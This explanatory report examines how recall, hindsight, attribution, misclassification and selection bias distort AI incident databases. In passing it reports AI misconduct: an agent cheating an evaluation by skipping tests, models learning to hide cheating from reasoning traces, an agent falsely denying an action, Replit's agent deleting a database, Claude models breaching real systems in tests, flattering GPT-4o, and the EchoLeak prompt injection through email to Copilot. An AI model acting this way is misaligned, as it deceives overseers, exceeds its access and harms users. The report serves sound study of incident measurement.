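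The buyer may be right. If the product analyses old emails and reliably detects machine-written text, the firm has learned something and the other manager is wrong. Even then, a difference between the two groups wouldn't show that buyers suffer more AI attacks. Bonaventure and colleagues' results for tranquillisers are also a reason not to infer the direction of the bias from a plausible explanation alone. A firm that has spent a lot on AI products might be slower rather than quicker to recall the harm they did.

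### Events from outside the survey period

Telescoping changes an event's reported date, not its cause, so it matters mainly for counts per year. It affects surveys more than repositories, whose editors work from dated articles. Some survey researchers use "recall bias" broadly and treat telescoping as one kind of it, as in *Potential Survey Error Due to a Panel Design* (Berzofsky, Moore and colleagues, 2020). In the stricter epidemiological sense, telescoping is recall bias only if one group does it more than another.

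*Telescoping error in recalled food consumption* (2022) reports the cleanest measurement of this error, from a randomised experiment in Addis Ababa. Interviewers visited some households twice, so that the first visit marked the start of the period they later asked about. They visited other households only once. Households visited once reported 16 percent more food by value, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 7.4 to 25.9 percent. Because households were assigned at random, the difference is very likely due to the lack of an earlier visit to mark the start of the period.

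Forgetting works in the other direction, and the balance between the two depends on how far back people have to think. *Response Effects in Surveys* (1974) offers a simple model:

reported events ÷ actual events = a × e^(−b₁t) × (1 + log₁₀(b₂t) ÷ t)

Here t is the length of the survey period, a is the share of events that people would report if there were no delay, b₁ is the speed of forgetting, and b₂ sets the amount of telescoping. For purchases such as furniture, appliances and car repairs, with t in months, estimates ranged from 0.05 to 0.10 for b₁ and from 2.5 to 5 for b₂. If a is 1, b₁ is 0.05 and b₂ is 5, people report about 20 percent too many purchases when asked about the past three months and about 37 percent too few when asked about the past twelve.

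When a survey covers about five months, the total is almost exactly right, but it includes some purchases from before that period in place of forgotten ones. The curve was fitted by eye to only three survey lengths, so it is a rough guide even for furniture. For AI incidents, it suggests that a survey covering a quarter and one covering a year could err in opposite directions, and that a plausible total doesn't guarantee a correct mix of causes.

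It is harder to predict which AI incidents people would misdate most. In Addis Ababa, most of the excess came from protein-rich foods that households seldom ate, but *Response Effects in Surveys* argues that people confuse the dates of frequent events more. Either a rare deepfake fraud or a weekly phishing email could therefore be the one that people misdate more.

In the US National Crime Victimization Survey, Census Bureau staff interview each household up to seven times, six months apart. Each interview gives people a reference point for dating the crimes they report in the next. The first interview has no such reference point, and it produces the highest crime rates. Berzofsky and colleagues found that nearly a third of all interviews in late 2009 lacked a reference point, some because a new family had moved in or someone had missed the previous round.

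But the reported rate of violent crime also halves between the second interview and the seventh. Couzens, Berzofsky and Krebs, in *Analyzing Potential Mode Effects in the National Crime Victimization Survey*, attribute this mainly to fatigue. Anyone who reports a crime has to answer many further questions, so people may learn to say no. Researchers have not been able to distinguish tired respondents from people who suffered fewer crimes. Berzofsky and colleagues still conclude that correcting for telescoping while ignoring fatigue gives the wrong crime rate.

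A breach survey that recruits new firms every year has no earlier interviews to check their answers against. If a wave of deepfake frauds hit in late 2025, firms might report them in both the 2025 and the 2026 surveys. Returning to the same firms avoids some of this double counting, but if "yes, we had an AI incident" leads to ten more questions, the firms' managers may tire of reporting incidents.

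Asking one manager to report for a whole firm means more incidents are forgotten. In a study of hospital stays cited in *Response Effects in Surveys*, people omitted 7 percent of their own stays and 14 percent of those of other members of their household. A security manager reporting what went wrong in marketing or payroll is also reporting other people's experiences, and those of many more people than a household contains. Reading out a list of AI incident types would help managers remember, but the same book found that such prompts don't reduce telescoping (remembering events as more recent than they were) and may increase it. Checking dated records reduces telescoping but does little to recover events that people have forgotten altogether.

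### Hindsight and the obvious mistake

Someone can remember every detail of an incident and still misjudge how foreseeable it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested this by giving people a short passage about an unfamiliar historical event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and four possible outcomes. He told some of them that one of the outcomes had occurred, then asked everyone how likely each outcome had been, given the passage. Readers who had been told an outcome gave it a higher probability than readers who had been told nothing about how the event ended.

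Replications of the original hindsight bias experiments have had mixed results, although psychologists often treat the effect as settled. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replication studies, lists three attempts. One from 2021, with 890 participants, found the effect, and two failed, including one from 2025. Three attempts are too few to dismiss hindsight bias, but their mixed results are a reason not to apply a number from the 1975 study to AI incidents.

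If hindsight bias carries over to incident reports, it would affect which of several true causes people choose. Before Replit's agent deleted the database, giving an agent access to live data may have seemed a reasonable convenience. Afterwards it looks reckless, and "poor access control" becomes the obvious cause to record. Hindsight can also lead people to blame the model, because an odd output that nobody thought worth reporting the week before now looks like a warning that the model was unreliable.

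This error would affect near misses differently from incidents that caused harm. Suppose two firms gave their agents the same excessive access, and one lost its data while the other had a backup. Staff at the first firm will probably blame the access rights, while staff at the second may blame a glitch. A repository that records both harms and near misses could then show access rights as a typical cause of serious incidents and glitches as a typical cause of minor ones, although both firms made the same mistake. The best protection against this error is notes written before the outcome was known, such as a risk assessment or a request for access.

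### Blaming the vendor, the user or the machine

Some evidence of self-serving attribution comes from AI incidents. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed 962 incidents in the AIID and read all the reports on the 48 incidents for which editors had tagged a response. They found only five official responses that a developer or deployer had volunteered. More often, a company's account reached the database as a quotation that a journalist or regulator had requested, and these statements often blamed a third party or the user.

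When *Sports Illustrated* was accused of publishing AI-generated articles under invented authors' names, its publisher named an outside company that it said had supplied the articles and assured it that humans wrote them. In another case, a program for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised. The developer's spokesperson replied that customers could tailor the model to their own practice.

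"Often" isn't a rate, and a statement that shifts blame may still be true. Hospitals may well have adjusted the sepsis model badly, for example. Most incidents have several but-for causes, so a company seldom needs to lie. It can pick a genuine cause that is somebody else's responsibility. After the Replit incident, Masad unusually pointed to his own company's platform, which makes his account more credible on this point.

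Blaming AI can also be self-serving. A firm that left a known flaw unpatched for six months may prefer to tell customers it suffered a "sophisticated AI-driven attack". The lawyer in *State v. Smith* had reason to deny using AI. The direction of the error depends on who reports the cause and what they stand to lose, and it can change over time. If courts began to hold deployers liable for their agents' mistakes, deployers would have more reason to blame developers. A database could then show a jump in incidents attributed to faulty models even if the models had not changed.

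Richards and colleagues also found that incidents in which one company both built and ran the system made up 45 percent of the database but only 33 percent of the incidents with tagged responses. When an incident has no tagged response, the recorded account comes mainly from victims, journalists and outside experts, who have fewer reasons to protect the company but also much less access to the facts.

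### The AI system as a witness

After an incident involving a language model, people can ask the model what happened. Users and journalists sometimes record its answer as the cause, as with the "confession" from Replit's agent. How reliable the answer is depends largely on when the model generated it.

An explanation the model writes after the event is the weakest kind. The model generates it from the text in the conversation, including the user's question. The answer may be an accurate summary if the conversation still contains the record of the agent's commands, but the model can produce a fluent account without that record. The wording of the question also affects the answer, because developers train models partly on users' approval and users tend to approve of agreeable answers. "Why did you ignore my instructions?" could well draw an apology for ignoring them, even if the fault lay in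 a tool that never passed the instructions on.

A model may also generate reasoning before it acts, known as a chain of thought or reasoning trace. This is better evidence because the model produced it before anyone knew there would be an incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of an OpenAI agent that cheated on an evaluation by skipping the tests of its code. The plan was plainly visible in its reasoning.

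But a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer, according to 2023 research cited by Ezell and colleagues. They also cite a 2025 finding that if developers penalise models for reasoning about cheating, the models can learn to leave it out of the written text. A bad plan in the reasoning trace is therefore fairly strong evidence about what went wrong, but the absence of one doesn't rule out the model as the cause.

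Denials warrant as much caution as confessions. In October 2026, OpenAI described a case in which one of its agents falsely denied taking an action.

These errors could easily differ between models and years. If a new version is more likely to produce an apology than the old one, its users will collect more "confessions", and a repository that relies on them will record more AI faults even if the software fails no more often. A log of the commands the agent sent avoids this problem because it shows what the agent did, although it may not show why.

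### What it takes to do better than guess

Ezell and colleagues describe what an investigator would need to establish why an agent caused harm. They sort possible causes into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, such as its training data or its system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives it). Contextual factors come from the situation, such as a vague request or a malicious web page. Cognitive errors are failures in handling the task itself, for example overlooking an important input, and Ezell and colleagues stress that the term doesn't imply a human-like mind. One incident can involve all three. The practical value of the scheme is that each suspected cause calls for particular evidence:

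| Suspected cause | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in an email or web page | The full text that the model received, with timestamps |
| A recent change to the model or its system prompt | The exact version and the developer's change log |
| A broken tool, or one with too much access | The tool's permissions, its error messages and its state before and after |
| A misreading of the user's request | The user's prompt, the reasoning trace and the agent's actions |

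They apply this to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email. Security researchers showed that an attacker could email hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it. The public record is enough to conclude that Copilot's filters failed to stop the instructions, but not to tell whether the model mistook them for the user's own request, or whether its processing distinguished them from the request and it followed them anyway. The two explanations call for different repairs, and choosing between them would require activity logs, reasoning traces and documents about Copilot's defences.

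According to Ezell and colleagues, the AIID and the OECD's monitor do not collect this kind of information. Companies hold it, but not always for long. In 2025 Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers choose to have nothing stored. A survey of the past 12 months may therefore cover events whose logs the AI provider deleted 11 months before the survey.

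A firm that kept logs can look up the cause of an incident. Without them it has to guess, and its guess will probably follow whatever its staff have been reading about. This would distort a comparison between, say, banks and small shops if banks keep better records. It could also distort a trend. As more firms log what their agents do, causes visible only in logs, such as hidden instructions, will become more common in the data even if attackers use them no more than before.

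Logs can't always show whether a hidden instruction caused a model's behavior. To test this, an investigator would ideally rerun the same version of the model on the same inputs, with and without the instruction. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers give investigators secure access for such reconstructions after severe incidents. Where no law requires this access, it would depend largely on companies' goodwill.

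### Reporters who do know the cause

Some people who report a cause have good grounds for it. The researchers who found EchoLeak wrote the malicious email themselves, so they knew what had triggered the leak even though they could not see inside Copilot. An engineer who has complete logs and can make the failure appear and disappear by changing one setting knows more than an outside investigator is likely to learn. A user can be a good witness to a simple fact. Aarons knew whether he had used ChatGPT on the New Mexico appeal, and he admitted that he had, although doing so could only hurt him.

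People also tend to remember unusual and serious things. In Bonaventure and colleagues' study, mothers reported few of their antibiotics but most of their prescriptions for epilepsy drugs and barbiturates. Sensitivity for these drugs was 80 percent among controls and 89 percent among cases, though only 24 mothers had such a prescription on record. A security team that spent three weeks rebuilding a network is unlikely to forget the break-in, and if it traced the cause at the time, it probably remembers that too.

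Even a developer with full access to its own system may not be certain what caused a failure. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI had the training data, the change logs and the model, but could only suggest that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, "may have played a part" in combination. Developers also have more to lose from some explanations than other reporters do, so their account of a cause deserves the most trust when they publish the logs behind it or when it counts against them.

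## How incidents are assigned to the wrong cause

Even when a developer publishes all its logs, someone still has to classify the incident. Between April and July 2026, Anthropic's Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. The OECD's AIM entry on the event, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), attributes it to "misconfigured test environments", which suggests human error. But the note explaining the entry's classification describes the event as a malfunction of the AI systems.

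A coder (a person or program that assigns labels) could defend either "human error" or "AI malfunction" from that entry. The better choice depends partly on whether the models had signs that their targets were real. Weeks later, SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic had found a fourth case, from January 2026, in transcripts that its first review had missed, and that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, was investigating. The original entry may never include METR's findings because of the AIM's four-day window.

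### The misclassification matrix

A misclassification matrix gives, for each true cause, the chance that coders will record it correctly or as each of the other causes. Here is an invented one with two causes, AI malfunction and human misuse:

| True cause | Recorded as malfunction | Recorded as misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | 80% | 20% |
| Misuse | 10% | 90% |

Each row adds up to 100 percent because every incident gets a label. The 80 percent is the sensitivity for malfunctions and the 90 percent is the specificity. Together with the true numbers, they determine the recorded total:

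recorded malfunctions = true malfunctions × sensitivity + true misuse × (1 − specificity)

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 incidents are malfunctions and 700 are misuse. Coders label 240 of the malfunctions correctly and mislabel 70 cases of misuse as malfunctions. The recorded total of 310 is close to the true 300, but if an engineer read those 310 cases to learn how AI systems fail, nearly a quarter of them would be about misuse.

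The next year brings another 1,000 incidents with exactly the same causes. The only change is that coders look harder for malfunctions, perhaps after a scandal or because their instructions are new. Sensitivity rises to 95 percent and specificity drops to 80 percent:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| True malfunctions | 300 | 300 |
| Malfunctions recorded correctly | 240 | 285 |
| Misuse recorded as malfunction | 70 | 140 |
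| Total recorded malfunctions | 310 | 425 |
| Share of those labels that are right | 77% | 67% |

Recorded malfunctions rise by 37 percent and recorded misuse falls from 690 to 575, although the actual numbers haven't changed. The coders now miss only 15 malfunctions instead of 60, but they wrongly record 70 more incidents as malfunctions, even though they are no more careless than before.

A single line of instructions could cause a shift like this. Mengesha and colleagues told their program to answer "indeterminate" rather than "false" when it was unclear whether an incident matched a question. The opposite instruction would probably have produced fewer partial matches from the same database.

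### When constant errors mislead

Misclassification is non-differential if the matrix is the same in all the groups or years being compared, and differential if the matrix varies between them, as in the example above.

Epidemiologists have a rule of thumb that non-differential error only weakens an association. With two causes, this is true on average, provided coders do better than chance. Suppose sensitivity stays at 80 percent and specificity at 90 percent while true malfunctions rise from 300 to 400 out of 1,000 incidents. Coders would record a rise from 310 to 380, which is 70 instead of 100. The recorded change equals the true change multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 0.7 here. An analyst who knew these error rates had stayed constant could therefore trust the direction of a large trend.

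The rule does not apply to a simple share, because a share involves no comparison that error could weaken. With the same matrix, coders would record 170 malfunctions if the true number were 100, and 520 if it were 600. The errors move every total towards 333, where the number of incidents wrongly coded as malfunctions equals the number of malfunctions missed, so they overstate a rare cause and understate a common one.

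With more than two causes, constant errors can even reverse a trend. Suppose coders also use the label "poor oversight", for cases where a person should have caught a problem and didn't, and that they often mistake these for malfunctions:

| True cause | Recorded as malfunction | Recorded as misuse | Recorded as poor oversight | True number, first year | True number, second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
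| Malfunction | 85% | 5% | 10% | 300 | 260 |
| Misuse | 5% | 90% | 5% | 500 | 340 |
| Poor oversight | 40% | 10% | 50% | 200 | 400 |

Coders recorded 360 malfunctions in the first year (255 + 25 + 80) and 398 in the second (221 + 17 + 160), a rise of 11 percent, although true malfunctions fell by 13 percent. The matrix was the same in both years, and the rise came from the extra failures of oversight, 40 percent of which coders counted as malfunctions.

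Merging categories hides the problem. If an analyst combined misuse and poor oversight into "not a malfunction", specificity would drop from 85 percent in the first year to 76 percent in the second. Error rates that were the same in both years with three causes would then differ between years. MIT's "entity" field merges many causes in this way.

Error rates can also differ between kinds of source. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), which used three language models to label 6,639 incidents by vote, reports that the models interpreted journalistic summaries and security records differently. If a repository took in more news stories each year, its error rate could therefore change from year to year even if its classifier stayed the same.

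### How kappa measures agreement

Researchers need a reference standard to fill in a misclassification matrix, but they rarely have one. Most instead measure how often two coders choose the same label. The raw percentage can greatly overstate the coders' reliability when one label is very common. The MIT classifier labelled 958 of 988 incidents (97 percent) "post-deployment". Two coders who each gave that label to a random 97 percent of incidents, without reading any reports, would agree about 94 percent of the time.

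Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that coders would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. If chance agreement is 94 percent and two coders agree on 97 percent of the files, kappa is (97 − 94) ÷ (100 − 94), or 0.5. By convention, researchers call values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and higher values "almost perfect", but these labels don't show how much error a trend can tolerate.

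Several studies report kappas for classifying AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues had people and a program judge whether incidents matched two questions, one about injuries involving autonomous vehicles and one about chatbots. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) classified how companies, courts and others responded to incidents. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) sorted outages of Microsoft's AI services by cause, and *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) sorted failures of deployed AI systems into six classes.

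| Study | What the coders judged | Size | Kappa between people | Kappa between program and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mengesha and colleagues | Match with the vehicle question | 3 people | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Match with the chatbot question | 4 people | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Popchanovska and colleagues | Type of response | 300 records, 2 people | 0.76 | 0.84 and 0.88 |
| Ranganathan and colleagues | Cause of an outage | 31 outages | 0.89 | – |
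| Bajaj | Class of failure | 20 incidents, 2 people | 1.00 | – |

In the top three rows, the program agreed with people more than people agreed with each other. This is encouraging for repositories too large for people to label, but neither study tested labels for causes. Mengesha and colleagues call their test a sanity check, since three people make only three pairs. In one chatbot pairing, the program and a person agreed perfectly, and the researchers suspect that the program's labels may have leaked to that person.

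Agreement on some items was also lower than the averages. The kappa between program and people was only 0.51 on whether the harm in the vehicle question had occurred, compared with 0.80 between people. Popchanovska and colleagues averaged over 32 types of response, and the two people's kappa for one of them, protections against conflicts of interest, was 0.17. Coders could give each record up to five labels, and the two people chose exactly the same set for just 27 percent of records.

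In two other comparisons, language models agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), a language model judged which of 171 work tasks were involved in each incident. Its kappa with the consensus of two researchers was 0.76, lower than the researchers' agreement with each other, so they rewrote its instructions. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), people who labelled AI security incidents had an average overlap of 0.71 (the labels both coders used, divided by all the labels either used), while ChatGPT's overlap with people was about 0.55. Models have improved a great deal since the 2024 study, but the two studies set different tasks, so comparing their results can't show how much models have improved at labelling incidents.

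### MIT's claim of parity with experts

MIT says on the AI Incident Tracker's website that the tool's agreement with expert consensus is "comparable to the agreement between 2 independent human experts", and refers to a forthcoming article. It also warns that some misclassifications are likely to remain. The published evidence is a June 2026 pilot in which MIT tested eight language models on ten incidents. All eight scored well above the human baseline on the causal labels.

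That result is weaker than it seems. MIT scored the causal labels by raw percentage, without correcting for chance, over 30 ratings (three fields for each of ten incidents). Ten of those ratings were for timing, and nearly every incident in the database is labelled "post-deployment". A model could get most of those ten right by giving every incident that label.

MIT compared the models with the two reviewers' consensus, but its "human baseline" was how often the reviewers agreed with each other. Suppose each reviewer makes one mistake in ten incidents, on different incidents, and they correct both mistakes when they talk. They would have agreed with each other on eight incidents, but each would have matched the consensus on nine. A model that matches the consensus on eight would equal the human baseline and still be less accurate than either reviewer.

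The baseline, which was the agreement between the two reviewers, was low for some other labels. For ordered ratings, MIT measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises a near miss less than a large disagreement. The reviewers' kappa was 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the level of risk under the European Union's AI Act. Four of the eight models agreed with the consensus on risk level less than chance would predict. MIT then clarified the instructions, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached the human baseline on the same ten incidents. Because those incidents had guided the revision, MIT plans to hold back a separate set to check future performance.

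MIT ran each model three times on every incident, and the models did not always assign the same labels. Opus 4.6 repeated its labels 94 percent of the time on average, compared with 69 percent for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The pilot makes it plausible that a good model reads incident reports about as consistently as a trained person. Ten incidents are far too few to estimate the error rate for any particular cause, which a trend analysis would need for each year.

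### Two coders and one wrong story

Kappa measures whether coders reach the same label when they repeat the work (reliability), not whether the label matches what happened (validity). Suppose a news agency reports that an AI agent emptied a customer's account, when an employee had actually run the wrong script. Two coders who read the story would both record an AI malfunction, agreeing perfectly on the wrong cause.

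In the example with 1,000 incidents, suppose the news presents 100 of the 700 cases of misuse as malfunctions, and two coders follow the news exactly. Their kappa is 1.00, but their specificity is 86 percent. Adding more coders would not reveal the error, since they would all read the same stories. The AIM's majority vote on whether an event is an incident or a hazard has a similar weakness, because five outlets that reprint one agency's story count as five votes for one reporter's account.

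Disagreement between coders shows the minimum rate at which they make mistakes. If two coders choose different causes from a list that allows only one, at least one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 20 percent of incidents, their average error rate must be at least 10 percent. It could be much higher, because this minimum leaves out incidents where both coders chose the same wrong cause.

Shared mistakes can also come from programs that process the text before anyone labels it. Popchanovska and colleagues had a language model extract a list of responses from each article, and their annotators saw only that list, so high kappas don't measure the accuracy of the extraction. Another model compared 375 extracted statements with the articles and judged 87 percent of them faithful. Most of the others had lost a hedge or an attribution, so that a company's claim was presented as fact. The errors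 were concentrated in articles that weren't in English, so a repository that expanded its foreign coverage could gain errors over time.

The annotators and the program were given only the names of the 32 types of response, not their definitions. Popchanovska and colleagues acknowledge that their test measures how consistently people and the program understand those names, not whether the labels follow the definitions. In one record, ChatGPT falsely said that a Norwegian man had killed two of his sons. The program labelled the record as a case of a company restricting its system, but the restriction in the article was Apple's suspension of an unrelated news-summary tool.

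Coders can agree on a label that isn't a cause, as they did in Bajaj's test, where kappa was perfect. Both coders noticed that invented court citations come from a language model's tendency to make things up, but they filed these cases under "safety and compliance", which describes the consequence. Anyone who used the labels to count model faults would miss these cases. The test was also small, with only 20 incidents, and not very independent, since Bajaj was one of the two coders and cites the other's work in the paper. Two coders who disagreed on 14 percent of such incidents in general would still agree on all 20 in a sample about one time in twenty.

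A dispute over the cause can also lead a database to record one event as two incidents. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) built a dataset of AI incidents from news in several languages. A language model writes down the cause that each article gives, and another program decides whether two articles describe the same event, partly by comparing those causes. The program is therefore less likely to group articles that give different causes, so one disputed event could enter the dataset as two incidents, each with a cause that looks uncontested.

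### Why outages are easier to classify

Ranganathan and colleagues studied all 156 serious outages of Microsoft's service for running AI models between April and June 2025. Their coders had postmortems, system logs and incident tickets, and checked their data with the engineers involved, so they had much better evidence than anyone who works from the news. They also had only four causes to choose from: infrastructure, model configuration, operations and the inference engine (the software that runs the model).

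Two coders also practised by applying a draft rulebook to about a fifth of the outages, then discussed their disagreements and revised the rules. Five engineers then labelled roughly 31 outages each. The kappa of 0.89 is based on only 31 of the 156 outages, which were labelled a second time. Because that sample is so small, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.75 to 1.00.

Outages are easier to explain than most AI harms, no matter who classifies the cause. The company controls the machines, its software records when the outage happened, and engineers can often confirm a cause by fixing it and watching the service recover. Nobody has to judge an attacker's intent or decide whether a person or an AI system was mainly responsible. A journalist writing about a chatbot user's death and a person classifying its cause from the article have none of these advantages.

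Even developers' own publications can lack detail about incidents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* takes 24 cases of AI agents misbehaving from public documents, nearly all of them Anthropic's technical reports on its models, and reports that many of the accounts contained too little information to grade the incidents easily. Journalists write news stories for a general audience, so incidents would usually be even harder to grade from those.

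Even with good records, an outage can be assigned to the wrong cause. When an outage had several contributing causes, Ranganathan and colleagues' coders recorded the one that appeared earliest in the incident summary. Any two careful readers will agree under that rule, but they may agree on the wrong cause, because an engineer may well begin a summary with the first symptom anyone noticed, such as requests timing out, even when a faulty machine caused it. About 60 percent of the outages were labeled "inference engine", and timeouts made up about 40 percent of those. Some of those timeouts may have been infrastructure failures. One way to check would be to compare each label with the repair that ended the outage.

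### Changing the classifier or the categories midway

When a repository changes its classifier, it also changes how often each cause is mistaken for another. This can happen without anyone deciding to do it. In April 2025 Mylius wrote that the MIT tool used the latest version of Claude Sonnet, so a new release from Anthropic could have changed the labels even if MIT had kept its own instructions the same. In his spot-checks at the time, the tool's severity rating differed from a person's by one or two points in about 20 percent of incidents.

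MIT now plans to reclassify the whole AI Incident Database with a new model and new instructions. This is better than using them only for new incidents, which could produce a sudden jump like the one from 310 malfunctions to 425. However, previously quoted totals will no longer match the site.

Even if every incident is reclassified, the error rate may vary by year. A recent language model may have been trained on years of follow-up coverage of a 2021 incident, including the results of lawsuits and investigations, but on nothing about an incident from last month. MIT's human reviewers had to set that kind of knowledge aside, but a language model may be unable to, so its labels could be more accurate for older incidents.

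Adding categories can also distort a series. Mylius counted 23 risk subdomains in MIT's taxonomy in April 2025, and MIT counted 24 in June 2026. Any incidents that belong in an added subdomain must previously have gone into others, so counts for some older subdomains could fall simply because the taxonomy changed.

Popchanovska and colleagues added nine types of response to an MIT list of 23 ways to reduce AI risks. The new types received between 37 and 42 percent of all labels in the three repositories they studied. The most common of these was "incident investigation". Coders using the old list would probably have filed many investigations under "incident response" or "testing and auditing". If a repository switched to the new list, its charts could show a sharp drop in incident response even if companies were responding as before.

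The simplest safeguard is to have the old and new classifiers label the same incidents for a while. If the old one records 310 malfunctions among 1,000 incidents and the new one records 425, analysts know the increase comes from the change of classifier. They would still need a reference standard for a sample of the incidents to learn which total is closer to the truth.

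## Which incidents reach a public database

Even if a repository classified every incident correctly, its totals could still give a false picture of what causes AI harm, because they include only the incidents that reached the repository. This distortion is called selection bias, and it arises when an incident's chance of entering the data depends on what researchers want to study, such as its cause.

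In a hypothetical year, chatbots give 1,000 people dangerous medical advice, and credit-scoring models wrongly refuse 1,000 people a loan. If each case of bad advice has a 5 percent chance of reaching the repository and each wrongful refusal has a 0.5 percent chance, the repository will record about 50 cases of bad advice and 5 wrongful refusals. Its readers may well conclude that bad advice is ten times as common, although the two harms are equally common and every label is correct.

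recorded ratio = true ratio × ratio of the inclusion chances

This ratio is distorted when one harm is more likely to be recorded than the other. Missing most incidents doesn't distort it by itself. If both harms had a 1 percent chance of being recorded, the repository would contain about 10 of each, a tiny but unbiased sample. You can't detect this distortion from the entries, because fifty accurate entries look the same whether they are all the cases that happened or one in twenty of them.

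### Six filters between a harm and an entry

An incident has to pass six filters to enter a public database, according to Mengesha and colleagues. The numbers in this table are invented, and show how many of the 1,000 cases of each harm are left after each filter:

| Filter | What has to happen | Bad medical advice | Wrongful loan refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm occurs and someone can notice it | 800 | 400 |
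| Attribution | Someone recognises it as a failure of AI | 400 | 40 |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and the record survives | 200 | 20 |
| Disclosure | The record reaches a person who reports it | 100 | 10 |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | 50 | 5 |
| Scope | The event fits the database's definition | 50 | 5 |

The two harms have the same chance of passing each of the last four filters, so the whole tenfold gap comes from detection and attribution. Because the chances multiply, a harm with half the usual chance of passing each of the six filters has one sixty-fourth of the usual chance of reaching the database.

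Mengesha and colleagues judge, without giving numbers, how likely different kinds of incidents are to reach a public database. The chances are high for a sudden, dramatic harm to an English-speaking person with the means to complain, such as when an American chatbot's shocking answer goes viral. They are moderate for discrimination revealed by a lawsuit and for terrorism cases that governments keep quiet. They are low for slow harms spread over many people. For example, a bank outside the English-speaking world might use a model that penalises certain postcodes, then replace it years later without anyone having described the pattern.

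The scope filter can also let in events that don't belong. In May 2026 the OECD's monitor applied the label "AI incident" to a Korean financial group's use of AI to detect 41 frauds and prevent losses of about 8 billion won. The frauds were real crimes, but the AI system reduced the harm.

### Someone has to blame AI first

Attribution is a more serious problem than the other filters because it selects incidents by the cause that researchers want to count. An incident enters an AI incident repository only if somebody has already blamed AI for it. A study of whether coffee causes ulcers would have the same problem if it enrolled only patients who blamed their ulcers on coffee.

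A person who is refused a loan usually gets a letter saying that she doesn't meet the bank's criteria. If she never learns that a model scored her application, she may blame the bank or her own finances, and no journalist will write about an AI failure. Suppose a newspaper reveals that the bank uses a model, and half, rather than a tenth, of the people who notice a wrongful refusal then blame AI. In the table above, 200 cases would pass the attribution filter instead of 40, and the repository would hold 25 entries instead of 5. Recorded incidents would rise fivefold even though the bank had treated its customers no worse.

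The number of recorded AI incidents can also fall while the harm grows. People recognise a clumsy imitation of a relative's voice as a fake, but as voice-cloning software improves, more victims could believe that they really spoke to their relative, or report an ordinary phone scam without mentioning AI.

This filter also limits what an audit can find. An auditor who investigates every entry in an AI incident repository can calculate its predictive value, the share of entries that belong there, and will find cases like *State v. Smith*, where the evidence doesn't establish that anyone used AI. But she can't calculate its sensitivity, the share of AI failures it includes, because the failures that people blamed on something else aren't in it. To find those, she would have to start from a wider set of events, such as all complaints about refused loans, and check which involved AI.

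### What researchers have measured

Nobody has measured the overall chance that an AI incident reaches a public database, but several studies have measured parts of the process. The AIID depends on a small group to record incidents, since the 123 named contributors made 84 percent of the submissions. Richards and colleagues found that most submitters had sent a single report, and that the most active ones were current or former editors of the database.

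Mengesha and colleagues learned from contributors that most submit articles they happen to read, although some use keyword alerts, searches and translation tools. Contributors' reading habits therefore affect the totals, even if the editors choose well. For example, if one of the busiest contributors set up an alert for deepfake scams, the number of recorded scams could rise within weeks.

The OECD's monitor, the AIM, often has too many entries, partly because its four-day window splits events that stay in the news into separate entries. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIM for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, nearly a tenfold rise. After they removed duplicates and articles about general patterns, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The count still rose,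 but the numbers are far too small to estimate the size of the rise.

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, compared the AIID with what companies tell their investors. They started with 1,389 incidents dated from 2019 to 2026 and could match 307 of them to 21 companies listed in the United States. For each matched incident, they searched the annual, quarterly and current reports that the company filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission in the following 12 months.

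The companies identified only 4 of the 307 incidents in their reports, or 1.3 percent (95 percent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). For three more, the company disclosed a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit, without describing the incident. For another 278, the company wrote only in general terms about the same kind of technology or harm. Chincholikar and Chawla also read all the relevant filings for 40 incidents in full and found no disclosure that their searches had missed.

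The companies may not have broken any rules. US securities law requires them to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and one faulty chatbot answer makes little difference to Alphabet's value. The incidents that appeared in filings mostly had large financial or legal consequences, such as a reported impact of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at General Motors' self-driving unit, Cruise. A database built from securities filings would therefore make AI incidents look rare and extremely expensive.

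The study measures what filings leave out, but because it started with incidents already in the AIID, it can't show which ones the database missed. It also had to drop 243 incidents because they involved private companies and 398 because the entry named only generic or individual actors. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the 307 remaining incidents. These companies may well have more incidents because they have so many customers, but journalists also watch them more closely.

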